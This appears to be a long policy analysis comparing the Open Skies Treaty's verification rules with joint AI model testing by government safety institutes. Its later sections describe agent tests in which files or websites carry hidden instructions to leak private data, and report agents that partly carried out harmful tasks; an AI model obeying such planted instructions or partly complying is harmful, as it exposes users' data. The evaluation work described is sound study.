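On a taxi flight, the observing Party's people on board are called flight representatives. They have as many seats as monitors on a larger aircraft and most of the same rights. They can also direct the host's sensor operators or, if they have told the host before take-off, operate the sensors themselves. The host is then not responsible for poor pictures caused by their handling of the equipment. Without this rule, each side could blame the other for a blurred film.

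| | Observing Party brings the aircraft | Observed Party provides the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Hidden or excessively sharp sensors | Weak or badly operated sensors |
| Who inspects before the flight | Up to ten people from the observed Party | Up to five people from the observing Party |
| What they inspect | The whole aircraft and its sensors | The sensors and related equipment |
| Who rides along | Flight monitors | Flight representatives |
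| What they may do with the sensors | Watch them in operation | Direct or operate them |

An observing Party can also borrow an aircraft from a third member. It then sends its own representatives and the observed Party sends monitors, so people from three governments may be on board. This let states without a suitable aircraft take part. Sharing was also common because it saved money. Members made about a hundred flights a year, according to Spitzer, and two or three states carried out some of them together.

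Governments also have some control over whom they admit. When a state ratifies the treaty, it gives the others a list of up to 400 people who may carry out its flights and watch the processing of its images. The others have 30 days to reject anyone on the list. They can also object later, and the treaty does not require them to give a reason. A government can therefore keep out a sensor operator it suspects of spying without proving the suspicion.

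A host could easily use this right to obstruct flights, for instance by rejecting all the best specialists. The list is long, so the sending state has some protection because it can choose many other people. The host must also issue visas to everyone it has accepted, either in advance and valid for at least two years, or within an hour of the team's arrival, so it cannot delay a flight by leaving applications unanswered.

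### How both sides guarded the images

The ban on transmission keeps all data on board until the flight ends. When film or tape is removed from a sensor, both sides watch it being sealed in a container. If someone tampers with the film before it reaches the laboratory, the other side should be able to see that the seal is broken.

Cheating is also possible in the laboratory, because poor chemicals or the wrong temperature can ruin a good photograph. Either state may arrange for the film to be developed. If the observed state does so, it must finish within three days of the aircraft's arrival at the airfield from which the observing team will leave the country. If the observing state takes the film home, it has ten days. The other state can send two officials to watch the opening of the film container and every later step. They may bring thermometers, stopwatches and equipment for testing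 the chemicals.

They also have a test strip, a piece of the same type of film with 21 patches, each exposed to a different known amount of light. The manufacturer's data show how dark each patch should become. If the developer is too weak, the patches will be too pale. The officials process one strip before the real film and normally do not continue until the result is correct. Each roll from the flight also has its own 21 patches, which go through the same chemicals as the pictures. Officials can use the strip to detect bad processing, but not to check whether the camera was in focus.

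Some aircraft carry two identical cameras and produce two original films. Under Article IX, the state that did not provide the aircraft chooses one film, and the other state keeps the second. The article does not explain this rule, but it gives the state providing the aircraft a reason to make both films equally good.

Suppose the French team in the earlier example secretly puts defective film in one camera, hoping to keep the good film and leave Russia with pictures that show less. Russia chooses its film at the end of the flight, presumably before either film has been developed, so it has an even chance of taking the good one. If the French tried this on five flights, their chance of succeeding every time would be 1 in 32. They would also risk being caught whenever the two governments compared their pictures.

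The choice is a much weaker protection on a taxi flight, because the host is photographing its own territory and hardly needs the images. It loses little by spoiling both films, so the observing Party has to rely on the test strip, its inspection of the sensors and its right to operate them.

If there is only one original, the observing Party gets it and the observed Party receives a first-generation duplicate, a copy made directly from the original, because each further round of copying loses detail. The laboratory must make this copy immediately after development and hand it over at once. Similar rules apply to tapes. For radar, the side that did not provide the aircraft can choose between the finished image and the underlying signal data, which its experts can process themselves.

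A flight that ends early usually still counts against both states' quotas. If it does not count, the observing Party may not keep the data, so it cannot abandon missions halfway to collect images without using its quota.

Both governments watch the images being produced, and each receives an original or a direct copy. If one later publishes a doctored picture, the other can contradict it with its own copy. Spitzer credits the images with a "high degree of undisputed authenticity", even though they show military bases and were taken by a rival.

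### Shared images, separate conclusions

The other members can also obtain the images. They learn from the mission report which sensors were on and when, and can then ask the observing Party for all or part of the data. They must inform the observed Party of the request. According to Spitzer, they pay only a nominal price.

The Soviet Union demanded "equality in acquiring and in access to information" from the beginning. Dunay and colleagues report that not everyone welcomed the idea and that agreement took considerable manoeuvring. The demand made sense for a country that lagged behind the West in sensor technology. A 2001 note prepared for the Russian parliament listed the data from other states' flights among the benefits of ratification. According to the note, part of the new material would amount to an estimated 6 or 7 per cent of Russia's total volume of information, and the treaty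 would partly compensate for Western superiority. After the United States withdrew in 2020, however, Russian officials wanted the remaining members to keep certain data from Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service.

It is unclear how often members asked for copies of images from flights they took no part in, so it is difficult to judge how much the smaller states gained from this right. Even if few governments used it, the right could have had some effect, because an observing Party that exaggerated its findings could not stop a third state from looking at the same images.

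The members discussed a central data bank at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but could not agree on what it should do. In February 2003 they instead asked the OSCE secretariat to help file and distribute information about the treaty. Without a common archive, a government that wanted to see an image still had to ask the state that had taken it.

Article IX also limits use of the images to the treaty's purposes, which are fairly broad. The images were not classified, but only state agencies could have them, so journalists and independent researchers could not check a government's claims against the film. Dunay and colleagues already considered this limit on access somewhat outdated in 2004, when anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of a metre or better.

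Each country's own specialists interpreted the shared images, usually in an intelligence unit, and the treaty did not require them to agree on what they saw. This work takes long training. Aerial cameras usually take overlapping photographs, so each point on the ground appears in at least two. An analyst who views a pair through a stereoscope sees the scene in three dimensions and can use an object's height to help identify it. To work out what a vehicle is doing at a base, the analyst also needs to know the base and the army that uses it. Two governments can therefore honestly reach different conclusions from identical film.

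Under this division, the observed Party could dispute a rival's interpretation of the images but not suppress it. If the members had needed a joint verdict on every flight, the observed Party could have used its veto in the Consultative Commission to block any conclusion it disliked. Similarly, two governments might accept the same record of a model's answers in an AI test and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

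The conflict in Ukraine showed how widely interpretations could differ. Members made more than a dozen flights over Ukraine and Russia in its first 17 months, some outside the normal quotas. According to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2022), Russian officials cited the flights as proof of their country's transparency and presented images from one of them to support their position. Other governments could examine images from the flights themselves, which helped diplomats in their discussions, but the events remain in dispute.

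## What the flights achieved and why the United States and Russia left

Members began making trial flights over one another long before the treaty entered into force. Spitzer puts the number at more than 400, and some produced information about military equipment that Russia had moved east of the Urals. By the time Russia left in December 2021, members had made 1,580 flights under the treaty, according to Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). Russia made 646 of these flights, and 449 were flown over Russia.

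Alliances largely determined where the aircraft went. NATO members agreed not to fly over one another and concentrated on Russia and Belarus, which together had to accept up to 42 flights a year. The United States had the same quota but received far fewer flights, because most of the other members were its allies. *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), from the German research institute SWP, reports about 200 American missions over Russia and Belarus since 2002 and about 70 Russian flights over the United States up to 2016. Russia used most of its quota in Europe, where it could also photograph American bases.

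### What governments learned

Western governments increased their flights in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. SWP counts 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine between March and July of that year. Open Nuclear Network gives a lower figure, over a dozen for the first 17 months, so the two probably counted different kinds of flight.

After a missile brought down a civilian airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, American crews could not fly Open Skies missions near the Russian-Ukrainian border on either side. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, said so almost a year later, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties, Closing Skies*. Western governments therefore could not use American flights to watch the area that mattered most, the stretch of border where Russian troops and weapons would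 have crossed.

In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States and several European countries made a special flight over Ukraine outside the quota system. SWP says the flight was meant to assess the situation, while Riddle, a journal on Russian affairs, treats it as a political signal of support for Ukraine, and it was probably both.

American critics of the treaty argued that satellites gave the United States better pictures, and the treaty's supporters mostly accepted this. In 2018, when routine flights had stopped, the Arms Control Association quoted an American speaker as saying that the United States could "live without that data" but that 32 other countries could not easily replace it.

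For those countries, the flights were also cheap. One mission could photograph 30 to 50 military sites, and Spitzer estimates that this cost less than buying the same number of high-resolution satellite images. Germany paid about €50,000, excluding its own staff, each time it rented the Swedish aircraft, or between €1,000 and €1,700 a site. A satellite image at short notice could cost up to several thousand dollars. Aircraft can also fly below clouds that block a satellite's view. Ukraine had more reason than most to care about the quality of the information, and it called aerial monitoring and data exchange with its partners an important source for assessing the military situation, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies*.

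Open Skies flights could help even a government with excellent satellites, because it often cannot show others its best pictures without revealing what its satellites can do. An issue brief by Deep Cuts, an arms-control research project, argues that a flight could confirm troop movements already seen by satellite, using images that the government could share and the observed state could not plausibly deny.

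When the United States decided to leave, the Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* offered to explore giving allies additional images to fill any gaps. These might have replaced much of the information from the flights, but a Baltic government would have depended on Washington to choose them. Under Open Skies, it could choose the route itself, and Russia would have had a copy of whatever it photographed.

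The Department of Defense also complained that Russia used the treaty to support propaganda and might use the images to select military targets. Some Republican senators had long called the Russian flights espionage. SWP replies that the sensors were jointly certified and that American escorts were on every flight. This answers the fear of hidden equipment well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about targeting. A picture of a power station taken with a permitted camera on an agreed route may still be useful to someone planning to attack it. Whatever the treaty said about permitted uses, inspectors could not check what analysts in Moscow did with the images.

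### Disputes over where aircraft could fly

Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, separated from the rest of Russia. In 2014 a Polish mission flew over it for several hours, and the authorities had to close the airspace to other traffic. Russia said the flight had endangered civil aviation, and it limited later missions to 500 kilometres over the region, although missions from Kubinka, near Moscow, could cover 5,500 kilometres in total.

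Russia claimed that a single flight of 500 kilometres could photograph up to 98 per cent of Kaliningrad. Spitzer thinks this possible only in rare conditions, with a panoramic camera at an altitude of about 10 kilometres and almost no cloud. A rough calculation supports his doubts. The region has an area of about 15,100 square kilometres, so a 500-kilometre flight would have to photograph a strip about 30 kilometres wide to cover it all. The widest strip Spitzer gives for the American panoramic film camera is about 23 kilometres, which would cover at most 77 per cent. Under low cloud the aircraft would have to descend to about 1,500 metres, where the new German and Romanian cameras cover a strip about 3.5 kilometres wide, and the flight would photograph less than an eighth of the region.

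Spitzer adds that in good weather one flight could still cover most known military sites. Such a flight would be less helpful for finding the region's Iskander missiles, because their launchers can move.

The limit was not unreasonable in itself. SWP notes that the treaty sets maximum distances partly by size, and the Czech Republic, about five times as large as Kaliningrad, has a 600-kilometre limit. Russia might well have negotiated a similar limit. But the treaty has no separate limit for Kaliningrad, and a member may not change the rules on its own. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over the region. In *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Davis considers the motive unclear but suggests Russia may have wanted to influence the debate about American withdrawal.

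The dispute over Georgia began with the 2008 war, after which Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of a border with a non-member. From 2010 Russia applied this rule to its border with the two regions and rejected flight plans that broke it. All the other members considered both regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply.

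The rule protected little military information, since a panoramic camera at high altitude can photograph ground well over ten kilometres to the side. But accepting the Russian rule would have implied accepting the new border. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing all Russian flights over its territory.

For several years this affected only the two countries and a narrow strip of land. But the members must agree by consensus on each year's distribution of flights, and in late 2017 Russia began insisting that it include Russian flights over Georgia. Georgia refused, so none of the 34 members could make a routine flight in 2018. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed Georgia's "destructive position" and credited a Russian gesture of goodwill with ending the deadlock. SWP also says flights resumed after Russian concessions, although it traces the original problem to Russia's recognition of the two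 regions.

In 2018 Russia also offered to reopen the border strip if Georgia admitted Russian flights. Georgia did not admit them, and in April 2019 Russia again made an American, Swedish and German team remove the strip from its flight plan.

The clearest breach came in September 2019. An American and Canadian team planned to fly over the Orenburg region during Tsentr, a major Russian military exercise. Russia signed the flight plan on 17 September. Two days later, after the team had completed the first part of the route, Russian officials said air traffic control would not permit the second. They then produced a notice that they had not mentioned during planning, closing the airspace within 150 kilometres of Orenburg airfield.

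The notice still allowed ordinary aircraft to fly above about 8,200 metres. The team offered to cross at about 11,300 metres, and Russia refused. According to Davis, Russia said it had safety concerns and that the Americans had rejected an alternative time. That time was after the exercise had finished in the area, when there would have been much less to see. Russia's position is hard to defend because the treaty does not let a host close an area in this way.

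Russia had complaints too. The treaty covers American islands as well as the mainland, but Hawaii did not open to flights until 2007, and the United States completed the paperwork for Guam and other islands only in 2016. The first Russian flight over Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands took place in 2019.

In 2017, the United States responded to the limit over Kaliningrad by restricting the length of Russian flights over the Hawaiian Islands and ending overnight stays for Russian crews at some airfields. Russia then closed three of its airfields to American missions. SWP says that Russian aircraft could no longer reach Hawaii under the American restrictions, while Spitzer says that all American territory remained open. The American restrictions did not persuade Russia to lift the limit over Kaliningrad.

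Members sometimes chose not to observe an area. In May 2014, Russia invited other members to fly over Crimea as part of missions over Russia. They declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian, so they stopped observing the naval base at Sevastopol, one of the most important in the region.

### How the two largest members left

The American government raised serious concerns about Russia in its annual compliance reports from 2005 to 2017, but Davis notes that it did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020, citing Kaliningrad, the Georgian border and the refused flight over Tsentr. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance.

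Most allies agreed that Russia was breaking the rules but did not think this justified leaving. In a joint statement, ten NATO members and two partner countries regretted the US decision and promised to continue with the treaty. According to SWP, only Georgia considered the Russian restrictions a substantial breach. SWP did not consider the disputes a convincing reason for withdrawal and attributed it to the Trump administration's growing distrust of multilateral agreements. Open Skies was the third arms-control agreement the administration abandoned, after the Iran nuclear deal and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

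The timing made the decision hard to reverse. The six-month notice period ended on 22 November, so the United States would be out before a new president could take office in January, and rejoining would normally have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The administration also ignored a law that required it to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice.

Each side could argue that the American exit had put it at a disadvantage. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia could still observe American forces in Europe, while the United States would no longer be allowed to fly over Russia. Russian officials expected Washington to keep getting pictures of Russia from its allies, while Russia had lost its flights over the American mainland.

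In November 2020 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, asked the remaining members to promise, in writing and with legal force, that they would admit Russian flights over all their territory, including American bases, and would not give the United States any data from flights over Russia. Graef recounts what followed in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia submitted a draft decision to the Consultative Commission on 11 December, and the members planned to discuss it on 25 January. On 22 December Russia demanded that they accept the draft by 1 January. Sixteen European states refused but offered to keep talking. Russia announced on 15 January that it would begin to withdraw.

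The treaty already prohibited members from passing the data to outsiders, so many governments doubted they needed a new rule, according to Riddle. But Russia's suspicion was reasonable. SWP thought NATO members would probably share what they learned, since allies routinely exchange intelligence, and that Russia probably received similar information about another treaty from its own allies. The Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* reports that Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of the Russian delegation, claimed to have "clear evidence" that Washington had asked its allies to sign documents promising to continue the transfers.

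A second promise would have been as hard to verify as the first, because inspectors can watch a laboratory make the authorised copies of an image but cannot follow every copy for years afterwards. Russia may have wanted a public commitment that would embarrass its neighbours if someone leaked the data. But it issued a ten-day ultimatum over Christmas and New Year, which suggests that it did not expect to get one.

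Moscow still said it might change course if the United States returned. As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticised the US withdrawal, but in March 2021 his State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia continued to violate would send the "wrong message". On 27 May the United States told Russia that it would not come back. President Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia from the treaty on 7 June, and the withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021.

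### What still operates

As of 2026, the treaty remains in force among the other 32 members, and the Consultative Commission still meets. But the two withdrawals removed about 80 per cent of the territory the treaty covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) had warned that without Russia it would serve only a "symbolic function".

Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so 28 of the treaty's 32 remaining members are NATO allies, which do not normally inspect one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, and Ukraine is at war. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft. BelTA's *MFA* (2025) reports that Belarus told the treaty's review conference in October 2025 that Germany and Romania had refused even to discuss renting it one of theirs. But Belarus said it would stay in the treaty. At the same conference, the Nordic and Baltic members condemned Russia's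 war against Ukraine in a joint statement, published in the Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna's *OSCC Review Conference* (2025).

Flights have continued on a small scale. In July 2025 a team from Portugal, Spain, Romania and the Benelux countries flew 711.5 kilometres over Bosnia and Herzegovina in a Romanian aircraft and took 600 pictures, mainly of military installations. Bosnian inspectors checked the aircraft and sensors beforehand, and all the participating countries received copies of the pictures. The Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025) says that only three aircraft, from Romania, Germany and Turkey, were then in use under the treaty. The procedures evidently still work, but they are now used mostly by countries with little reason to fear one another.

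### Where the treaty failed

All three violations that Washington cited were about access. None involved a hidden sensor, an excessively sharp camera or a falsified image. There were also technical problems, including slow certifications, the American refusal to sign the Tu-214ON's certification and a shortage of reliable aircraft. The two American planes dated from the 1960s and sometimes broke down during missions. These problems delayed and prevented some flights, but neither Washington nor Moscow gave them as its reason for leaving.

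Better rules might have prevented some of the damage. If the previous year's quotas had carried over whenever members failed to agree on new ones, most members could probably have flown in 2018. The consensus rule had also allowed a dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join to paralyse the Commission from January 2011 to July 2012. But no quota rule could have settled who owned Abkhazia or Crimea, or kept a government in the treaty once it wanted to leave.

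Spending on new aircraft did not protect the treaty either. In 2019 Spitzer saw that spending as a sign of members' commitment. Congress had approved $222 million for two American planes, and Germany had just received one that cost about €120 million and could fly far beyond the Urals. A year later the US Air Force cancelled its purchase. The German aircraft came into use only after Russia had closed its airspace to treaty flights.

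One attempt to compare Open Skies with other agreements looks at the strength of their verification rules. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala. They combined six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
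- how many phases of a weapon's life the rules cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions for national technical means, such as satellites

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5, and the other two variables have lower weights.

| Agreement | Score |
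|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Open Skies scored above the average for agreements on high-risk weapons, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its automatic triggers and the access it gives. They attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to inspect the other and had the means to do so. This explanation fits the three top-scoring treaties but not the Iran deal, under which inspectors examined only one side's nuclear programme.

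The two decimal places suggest more precision than the method can provide. The scores come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and the weights are the team's own judgement. Users can change the weights in an interactive version and see how the ranking shifts. None of the six variables directly measures joint certification of equipment or equal access to the results, the two features of Open Skies most relevant to AI testing. The scores also describe an agreement's rules and have little to do with how long it lasts. All four agreements with the highest scores have ended or broken down, while the Antarctic Treaty, with one of the lowest, is still in force.

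Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept AI reporting requirements and inspections triggered by specific events more easily than deep access to models or training data. The Open Skies record gives this some support, since members argued much more about where they could fly than about what they had to report. But reporting alone would leave a rival government with results it could not check, as with CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

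## What governments have found when they test AI models together

Ten national and regional authorities have been testing AI models together since 2024. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. That November they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

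China and Russia are not members of the Network. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says one aim of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence". The Network's evidence therefore comes from friendly governments that want their results to match. Rivals would run into the same technical problems and have less reason to believe that a discrepancy was an honest mistake.

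### How one model got two scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. One of their tests was GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean one.

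To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The cause was two minor choices: the limit on the length of the model's answer, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the parsing rule, which a program uses to pick the final answer out of the model's reasoning. After the institutes corrected the differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, compared with the British score of 94.8.

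An invented example shows how this can happen. A model correctly calculates that a shop has 42 apples left, then adds that the shop started with 60. If the scoring program takes the last number in the response as the answer, it records 60 and marks the model wrong. The model also fails if the length limit cuts the response off before it reaches 42.

Singapore's correction reduced the model's measured failure rate from 10.1 per cent to 3.8, which meant that more than half of its apparent mistakes had come from the test harness. The institutes could discover this because they shared their code and logs with one another. If two rivals had exchanged only scores, neither could have told a parsing error from a deliberately weak test.

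The pilot also included SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. This time the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. The scores differed because the institutes had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, not because of a bug. The right amount of effort depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

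### Translation and AI graders

In the next exercise, Singapore and Japan led a study of whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The Network summarised it in February 2025, and the full report is *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The members took 699 English prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model, and translated them into up to nine other languages. Singapore put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own set-ups.

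Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. These figures come from a single run per language, although repeated trial runs in English and Japanese had given similar results.

A third AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them too. Some answers were hard to classify. In Cantonese and Kiswahili, for example, a model might warn the user and then give part of the harmful instructions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 18.9 per cent in Japanese, so the problem was not limited to languages with little training data.

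In the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, the UK tested Mistral Large on a public benchmark, Cybench, and an internal French one, with ten attempts at each task. The members had learned from the pilot and agreed on all the prompts before they started. This saved time in the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

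### The agent exercise of July 2025

The Network's largest exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The exercise was meant to improve the tests, so the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), does not name the models.

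The fraud and leakage part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was innocent but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction. The remaining tasks were vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

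Singapore ran two models once in each language. Human reviewers passed the larger model on 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14 to 35 per cent. With so few tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

Translation was harder than in the previous exercise because agents use software tools, and the members had to decide which parts of the code to translate. If they translated a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, which sometimes made an agent look safer than it was. On the leakage tasks, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

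Two AI models also graded the agents' work. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but in Mandarin both were stricter. In one task the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. In other tasks the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The human reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because the agent had not finished.

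Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The larger model's published English pass rate is 60 per cent in the chapter on French but 57.1 per cent in the chapter on Farsi. The teams may have treated unclassifiable answers differently.

### What changed the cybersecurity scores

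The cybersecurity part gives better evidence about the effects of individual settings, because the evaluators changed one setting at a time and made ten attempts at every task. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The agent has to find a hidden string of characters in each task. The United States did not take part, but the Cybench software came from CAISI.

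| What the evaluators changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Set of tasks | The largest effect: Model E solved about two-thirds of attempts on Intercode and a tenth on Cybench |
| Temperature | Higher values lowered Model E's scores; Model F's hardly changed |
| Token budget | Doubling it from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes |
| Prompts | Extra instructions on how to reason lowered some scores by about 5 points, not a statistically significant effect |
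| Tools | Agents usually found a way round a missing tool, at a high cost in tokens |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. When the evaluators raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39 per cent. The report's closing list of findings lists this decline under Model F, apparently by mistake, since the detailed analysis repeatedly identifies Model E.

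Seah and colleagues think Model F was less sensitive to temperature because two other settings restricted it to its most likely next tokens. Model E had no such restriction, so two evaluators who agreed to test every model at a temperature of 1.0 would still be testing the models under different conditions.

Model E used up its entire token budget on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but a larger budget hardly helped because the model mostly kept repeating plans that had already failed. Stronger models may make better use of extra tokens. The Network's later guidance cites British work in which larger budgets raised success rates on cybersecurity tasks.

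A single attempt was often not enough to show whether a model could do a task. Over ten attempts at each Intercode task, Model E had both successes and failures on 49 per cent of the tasks, and Model F did on 57 per cent. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The tests themselves also had faults. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts, probably because the test environment prevented them from downloading a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. Stronger models might have worked around many of these problems, so the faults do not account for every failure. But a joint inspection could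 have caught the wrong file name before the test, much as Open Skies visitors could measure a calibration target before the aircraft flew over it.

### The same test on two sets of equipment

The larger exercise had left open whether two institutes would get the same results if they agreed on the tasks and the grading but each built its own test software. Singapore and South Korea then examined this question, as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports. Each institute contributed six realistic office tasks, such as arranging a meeting with another company without revealing that the employer was thinking of suing it. Both institutes tested the same three models ten times on each of the 12 tasks, using the same AI grader and, for each task, the same list of yes-or-no questions.

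The software differed in several ways. In Singapore's version, an AI model playing the user talked to the agent directly, while in South Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. South Korea also connected some agents to live services where Singapore used simulated ones. The results below are for the six tasks Singapore designed.

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's software | Fully correct, South Korea's software | Fully safe, Singapore's software | Fully safe, South Korea's software |
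|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Both institutes found that Model B was by far the safest with data. But it ranked first for correctly completed tasks on Singapore's software and last on South Korea's. Each figure is based on about 60 runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 23-point drop.

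The institutes had kept some of the differences on purpose, to see whether a problem would appear under varied conditions. Their scores might have been closer if matching them had been the only aim. But the result suggests that rivals would need to agree on the software itself, because a shared set of tasks and grading rules still allowed opposite rankings. It also suggests that large differences between models may remain after a change of software when smaller ones do not. Open Skies members had a similar problem with the German and French calibration targets.

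### What the members have agreed on

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus that the Network published in February 2026. Under these, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, match their elicitation effort to that purpose, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should check the results for errors, estimate uncertainty, and report each evaluation separately, with main findings that non-specialists can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Governments are unlikely to object to any of these points, so the list would settle few disputes.

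More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul. The network's *Best Practice* covers tests that a program or an AI model grades. Some of its advice is specific enough for an inspector to check, but much of it depends on the evaluator's judgement.

| Subject | What an inspector could check | What the evaluator decides |
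|---|---|---|
| Test items | Whether the final score comes from items that the evaluator did not use to tune the prompts | How many items to keep for the final score |
| Records | Whether the logs are complete and identify the model version, its provider, the exact code and all settings | Which settings to use |
| Elicitation | Whether there is a record of each change and its effect | When the model has had a fair chance |
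| Grading | Whether every model faces the same criteria and grader | How closely an AI grader must agree with people |
| Repeats | Whether the number of attempts is on record | How many attempts are enough |

The rules on records are the most useful for certification. Records should include the commit hash, a string of characters that identifies one exact version of a program. Two governments can compare hashes to confirm that they are looking at the same code, but they would still need to know that this code produced the results.

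The document gives few numbers, and most of them are starting points. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score. For a benchmark of 40 tasks, such as Cybench, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the published result, and a single task could change the score by 8 percentage points or more, so the document is sensible to call the split a rule of thumb. It sets no limit comparable to the 30-centimetre limit of Open Skies, and it does not specify how far apart two evaluators' scores may be before one of them must be wrong.

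Its scope is also narrow. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Governments worried about hacking or biological weapons would need several of these. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Open Skies similarly shared images and left each government to analyse them, but the Network has not yet agreed on how to share test results, the equivalent of those images.

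What evaluators should disclose was one of five questions that the members left open in February. They also had not settled:

- whether every test should rest on a theory of how a model could cause harm
- what to put first when money and time are short
- how flexible a standard report should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone

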